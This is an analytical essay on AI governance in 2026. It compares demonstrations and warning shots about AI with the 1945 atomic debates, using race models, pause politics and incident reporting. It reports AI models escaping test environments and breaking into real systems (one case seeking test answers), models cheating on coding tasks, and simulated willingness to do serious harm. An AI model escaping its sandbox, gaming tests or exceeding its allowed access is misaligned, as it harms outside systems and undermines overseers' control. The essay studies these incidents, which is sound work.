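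The administration had itself slowed American companies that summer. Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public late. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. These measures controlled who could use a finished model but left Anthropic and OpenAI free to train the next ones. A pause of the kind Bessent rejected would have had to stop that training.

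## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants around the world, as a guide to governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons to think the comparison is misleading. AI is useful for almost everything, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Finally, AI's value grows gradually, while even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position.

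Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that private companies build most AI and that peaceful models can't be separated from harmful ones. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But they grant that the comparison with the bomb has some basis, because training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. According to AI Frontiers, this bottleneck is unlikely to last, since smugglers already get Nvidia's chips into China and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up.

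These objections are mostly reasons not to copy the rules that keep countries from acquiring bombs. The demonstration argument depends on how governments behave once a technology frightens them, which has little to do with uranium. Still, the differences affect each of its premises, especially the one about cost.

### Warnings that anyone can hear

The argument starts from the claim that words have not moved decision-makers. Franck's committee could hardly test this, because the Espionage Act kept its report from Congress and the press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, was able to warn the public directly. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the post went viral, and Anthropic's chief executive,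 Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Altman agreed the same day. President Trump dismissed such warnings as a hoax that month, but on 29 September he signed a safety accord with the heads of six companies.

Warnings about AI evidently had some effect. By mid-September, *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) described talk of "existential" risks as mainstream. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, because they came after two months of news about AI models breaking into outside systems.

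The obstacle has also changed. In 1945 the scientists needed a demonstration partly because they could not speak publicly. Warnings about AI are public, but many come from companies that profit when people think their products are powerful, and many people do not believe those companies. *What should the EA community be doing now* (Leong, July 2026) asked how campaigners should use the sudden attention, and one reply reported that people on Reddit treated anyone who believed in AI's capabilities as a shill for the industry. A demonstration that outsiders can check is useful against that kind of doubt, as the British government's tests of Mythos were.

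### What people doubt

A demonstration changes the minds only of people who doubted what it shows. The two Soviet observers at Bikini knew the bomb was powerful. They doubted that the Americans would give it up, and a bigger explosion could not have removed that doubt.

People are calm about advanced AI for at least three reasons. Some think it will not become capable enough to be dangerous. Others expect it to be very capable but to do what people ask. A third group expects some misbehaviour but trusts companies and governments to stop it in time.

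| Doubt | What could answer it | Evidence from 2026 | What a sceptic can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not be capable enough | A capability demonstration | Mythos finding software flaws that people had missed for decades | This is a useful tool, and people will decide how to use it |
| AI will not do harm that nobody asked for | A model misbehaving in realistic conditions | Break-ins during tests | Somebody set up the tests badly |
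| People will always be able to stop it | Only a failure to stop it | None | Each incident ended with people still in charge |

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune, and had worked out the plan themselves. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet connection, but a setup mistake had given them one.

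Anthropic's accounts of its incidents suggest why misbehaviour is harder to demonstrate than capability. Everyone at Trinity could agree that the bomb had exploded, but even Claude's own developer took weeks to decide whether the model had misbehaved or made an honest mistake. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Its researchers later re-ran parts of the worst incident with stronger signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. By September, the company blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having relied on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

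Specialists can usually find a reason in a model's instructions or training for what it did. They may then feel they would have predicted it and see no need to change their minds. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson of the Hugging Face breach was that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI had gone rogue. Anthropic's experiments concern another company's models, but they suggest that such incidents were not only publicity.

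None of this answers the third doubt. Anthropic found no sign that its models had hidden what they did, worked together or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Nobody could safely stage a permanent loss of control, because a loss that people recovered from would not be permanent. The atomic scientists had a similar problem. They could show officials one explosion, but they feared a war between two countries with hundreds of bombs, which officials had to imagine.

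### Getting used to it

The whole world learned of the atomic bomb within a day of Hiroshima, whereas AI has improved in steps, each only somewhat more alarming than the one before. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists models that cheated on programming problems or tried to escape in laboratory tests. They write that the world's response was "a collective shrug", and they expect a slightly more competent attempt will not be news either. They also point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so people may see little harm until the danger is extreme.

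Several events before July 2026 could have caused more alarm than they did, and Washington did little about any of them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) starts with Anthropic's report in November 2025 that a Chinese state group had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several hacking operations. Over the following winter an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had got out of a test environment, but the details were deep in a 244-page document.

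The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident drew a reaction partly because the companies stressed that it mattered. On this view, a warning shot is like a deliberate demonstration because somebody has to present it well. But the essay also notes that OpenAI's models had done something new by finding and using an unknown software flaw, so the attack's seriousness may explain some of the reaction. The victim had also gone public on 16 July, five days before OpenAI did.

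The first atomic bomb used in war destroyed a city, but because AI progress has been gradual, people could learn that AI models hack computers while the damage was still small. Altman hoped for roughly this when he argued for releasing weak systems early, though it helps only if people react to that early damage.

### Whether governments need a disaster

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns campaigners not to build their plans around a future shock. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, recalls that France responded to the German threat in the 1930s by finishing the Maginot Line, which the German army then went around. He gives several reasons why an AI shock might be just as useless:

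- Near misses rarely make headlines, and good safeguards may prevent the small harms that would have served as warnings.
- A cyberattack or an epidemic may be over before anyone establishes that AI was involved, and governments will have responded with firewalls or vaccines.
- The event that catches on may concern a side issue, such as a faked video.
- Politicians choose their positions the first time, so a later and more relevant shock counts for less.

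Other people think officials can act without a disaster. They argue that politicians often wait for one because their own lives are not at stake, but an AI that could kill everyone would kill politicians too. They also note that governments understood what atomic weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. Roosevelt, for example, had only letters and reports to go on, which is good evidence that words can convince a government. But he decided to build the bomb, so his case is poor evidence that warnings would lead a government to show restraint.

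Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 count against some of Leicht's claims. The attack on Hugging Face was close to a near miss, yet within two days of OpenAI's disclosure there was a House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. By October, Dempsey was describing a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

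The first reaction had not used up the opportunity, either. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious bills in Congress, all of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models, and rated the two newest as the strongest so far. But none had become law, and in September Republican senators had stopped two earlier safety bills from moving quickly.

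Leicht's worry about the wrong kind of attention looks better founded. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote. That question combines fear of dangerous models with anger about how much water and electricity data centres use, so a politician could satisfy many of these voters without restraining any models.

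Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Leicht that a shock does not determine which policy follows. Covid did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them, because some officials already wanted to. Both examples fit what happened after Sputnik, when people with a plan ready got most of what they wanted. They suggest that proposals for restraint are worth preparing in advance, however likely a warning shot is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also asks how researchers might set up controlled scenarios as convincing as a real incident.

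Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that AI governance will not require a similar catastrophe. The record is a little more encouraging, because the talks after Hiroshima failed, and the agreements that governments kept owed more to fallout from tests, which did far less visible damage.

### How fear can speed up a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why even a clear warning shot might not slow a race to build very powerful AI. A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Finishing first is worth V to a developer and finishing second is worth S. With probability q the winner's system causes a disaster, which costs everyone H. Finishing first is then better than finishing second by

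(V − qH) − (S − qH) = V − S

and H has dropped out. Learning that the disaster would be worse than expected makes both outcomes worse by the same amount, so the developer has as much reason to hurry as before.

Now suppose that the developer trusts itself more than its rival. It puts the chance of disaster at q₁ if it wins and at a higher figure, q₂, if the rival wins. Finishing first is better by

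V − S + (q₂ − q₁)H

which grows with H. If V is 10, S is 0, and the two chances are 10 and 30 per cent, raising H from 20 to 40 raises the advantage of winning from 14 to 18. The warning shot has made the race faster. The paper concludes that such an event helps only if it changes what the players stand to gain or lose, for instance by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

This explains why Bessent could take the danger seriously and still want America to win. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides stop. If they do, neither incurs qH, so stopping together becomes more attractive as H rises. Fear can therefore strengthen the case for an agreement while making each side more eager to win if there isn't one. The same was true in 1946, when the outcome depended on whether either side believed the other would stop.

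### Who could renounce, and who could check

Franck's committee wanted the United States to show the bomb and offer to give it up. A restricted release looks a little like this, because the company shows an AI model but withholds it from the general public. But the company gives up only some sales, since it keeps the model, lets chosen customers use it, and goes on to train the next one.

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to giving something up in September 2026. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access, and Altman promised to match it. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Elon Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but announced no similar commitments. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies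 had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

| | The Franck offer | A restricted release | The September pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The government that owns the weapon | One company | Two companies |
| What they give up | Future use of the bomb | Wide sale of one model | Some speed |
| Who has to match it | Other governments | Nobody | Competitors, who can refuse |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Government testers and selected users | Evaluators whom the companies let in |

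Truman could have renounced the bomb for the whole country, but an AI company cannot bind its competitors, and the lawsuit suggests that it may break the law by trying to reach an agreement with them. The American government could bind all the American companies, but Trump promised on 19 September that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth, and it could not bind developers in China.

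Outside inspection has gone better than renunciation, at least where companies cooperate. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack using OpenAI's records and, according to Platformer, published 91 pages on it. Anthropic agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks for a similar investigation, with staff free to share confidential information. The White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external auditors.

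Companies have sometimes been slow to report incidents when they had a choice. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a health statistics site, and then wrote to a general public inbox. No federal law in the United States clearly requires such reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but defines the term so narrowly that no break-in has clearly qualified. The European Union's AI Office received a report on the Hugging Face attack, judged it insufficient and opened an investigation.

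Checking would be much harder for a foreign government. Other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from outside, but training a model leaves no fallout. The United States and China would have to inspect each other's AI companies, and inspectors who saw enough to verify a promise might also see enough to copy a method. AI Frontiers has also published a more hopeful view, that the two countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major developers. That may be technically feasible, but it resembles the inspections Stalin refused in 1946.

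### What showing a model gives away

Hiroshima persuaded Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb was worth its enormous cost. AI developers don't need persuading because they are already spending as fast as they can. Proof of feasibility therefore reveals less to rivals than it did in 1945, but they can still learn what to aim for from news of a particular ability.

Letting people use a model gives away much more than demonstrating it. A rival can ask it many questions and train a weaker model on the answers, which is called distillation. The bomb had no equivalent, because watching repeated explosions would not have taught anyone to build one. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling their models, but how much this has helped those companies is uncertain.

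| What the developer does | What rivals get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a result | Knowledge that the ability exists | No |
| Gives selected users access | The same, plus anything those users leak | Mostly, by ending access |
| Sells access to everyone | Answers to train on | Only in part, since rivals keep the answers |
| Publishes the model | Everything they need to run and change it | No |

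If the aim is to warn governments without helping rivals, a restricted release is a better way to demonstrate a model than selling it widely. Publishing the model's weights is the worst way, because others can cheaply remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

The American lead in atomic weapons lasted four years. In AI, Klyman and Piliero found in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download, and Anthropic's Jack Clark expected others to match Mythos within months. A leader with a short lead has less to lose by demonstrating a capability, but also less time to negotiate over it. Nine years passed between the Bravo test and the 1963 test ban treaty. A company with a lead of a few months will have no unique capability left to renounce long before governments finish negotiating.

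*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could completely lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release catastrophically dangerous models, and that nobody may notice when this happens. If that is right, a demonstration that spreads methods or models could make an agreement permanently impossible, which is worse than starting a race early.

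### Christiano's case for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued the opposite in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had helped start a project that tests models for dangerous abilities, and he wanted it to publish more of its findings. Critics feared that this would attract investment and speed up AI development.

He answered that the people building AI already know roughly what their models can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders, including officials. Developers were also already short of chips and trained staff, which limited how much extra enthusiasm could speed them up. He also thought that governments respond largely to what AI can do, and the events of 2026 support this.

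Part of his argument concerned "agents", programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would have used up some of the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about two days now, because researchers will have more realistic systems to study. By those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. Overall, he made what he called a wild guess that sharing information did five to ten times as much good as harm.

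Nobody can check these numbers, and they depend on people using the later time well, which Barnett's closing window puts in doubt. Christiano's argument also covers only information about existing models. He was ambivalent about faster progress in agents and strongly discouraged anyone from deliberately speeding it up for the sake of safety.

### Building a stronger model in order to show it

That restriction matters because the scientists of 1945 were deciding what to do with a bomb that the government had already paid for. In the small model of their choice, a demonstration leads to agreement with probability p, agreement is worth A, and an earlier race costs D. Somebody who must first build the thing also pays a cost B, which includes the danger created by its existence. They pay it whether or not an agreement follows, so the demonstration is worth

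pA − (1 − p)D − B

and this is more than zero when

p > (D + B) / (A + D).

With A at 10 and D at 2, as before, a building cost of 3 raises the threshold probability of agreement from one in six to five in twelve. At a cost of 10, building would at best break even, and only if agreement were certain.

| Situation | Chance of agreement needed |
|---|---|
| The model already exists (B = 0) | 1 in 6 |
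| Someone else would build it soon anyway (B = 1) | 1 in 4 |
| The developer has to build it first (B = 3) | 5 in 12 |
| The same, but agreement is worth half as much (A = 5) | 5 in 7 |

Developers often have the second case in mind. If a competitor would train the same model a few months later, building it now adds only the harm of those few months. But every developer can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, together they create the full danger even though each counted only a small part of it.

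The last case reflects AI's usefulness. The public would have lost very little in medicine or wages by giving up atomic bombs, but it might lose a good deal of both under an agreement to hold back AI. Such an agreement is therefore worth less, even if it removes the same danger.

Profit changes the calculation for a private company. Suppose that a company counts every cost to society but adds its own profit, R. It will then go ahead when

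p > (D + B − R) / (A + D).

With B at 3, a profit of 3 lowers the threshold back to one in six, and a profit of 5 lowers it to zero, so the company would build and show the model even if it saw no chance of an agreement. Its managers may believe the demonstration argument, but they would do the same if they didn't.

A company can reply that it would have built the model for its customers anyway, so B should not count when it decides whether to show the model. That is a fair point about showing the model, but the company cannot then also claim that it built the model in order to demonstrate it.

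### When the test does the harm

An AI company has to test a model before it can demonstrate anything, and the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. The Bravo accident also happened during a test, but the AI incidents were harder to notice than ash falling on a fishing boat. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed one of its four incidents, which dated from January. It later scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Dempsey cites one account that puts the total across all the companies in the tens of thousands.

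AI companies can respond by isolating their tests better, much as governments moved nuclear tests underground. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. If the public objects only to models that break out of tests, better isolation will satisfy it, and companies can go on training stronger models.

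Anthropic does not think isolation is enough. It wants its models to behave well even when other safeguards fail, and it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in AI development. In a simulated version of its worst incident, the model involved was willing to do serious harm about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how they would behave on the real internet.
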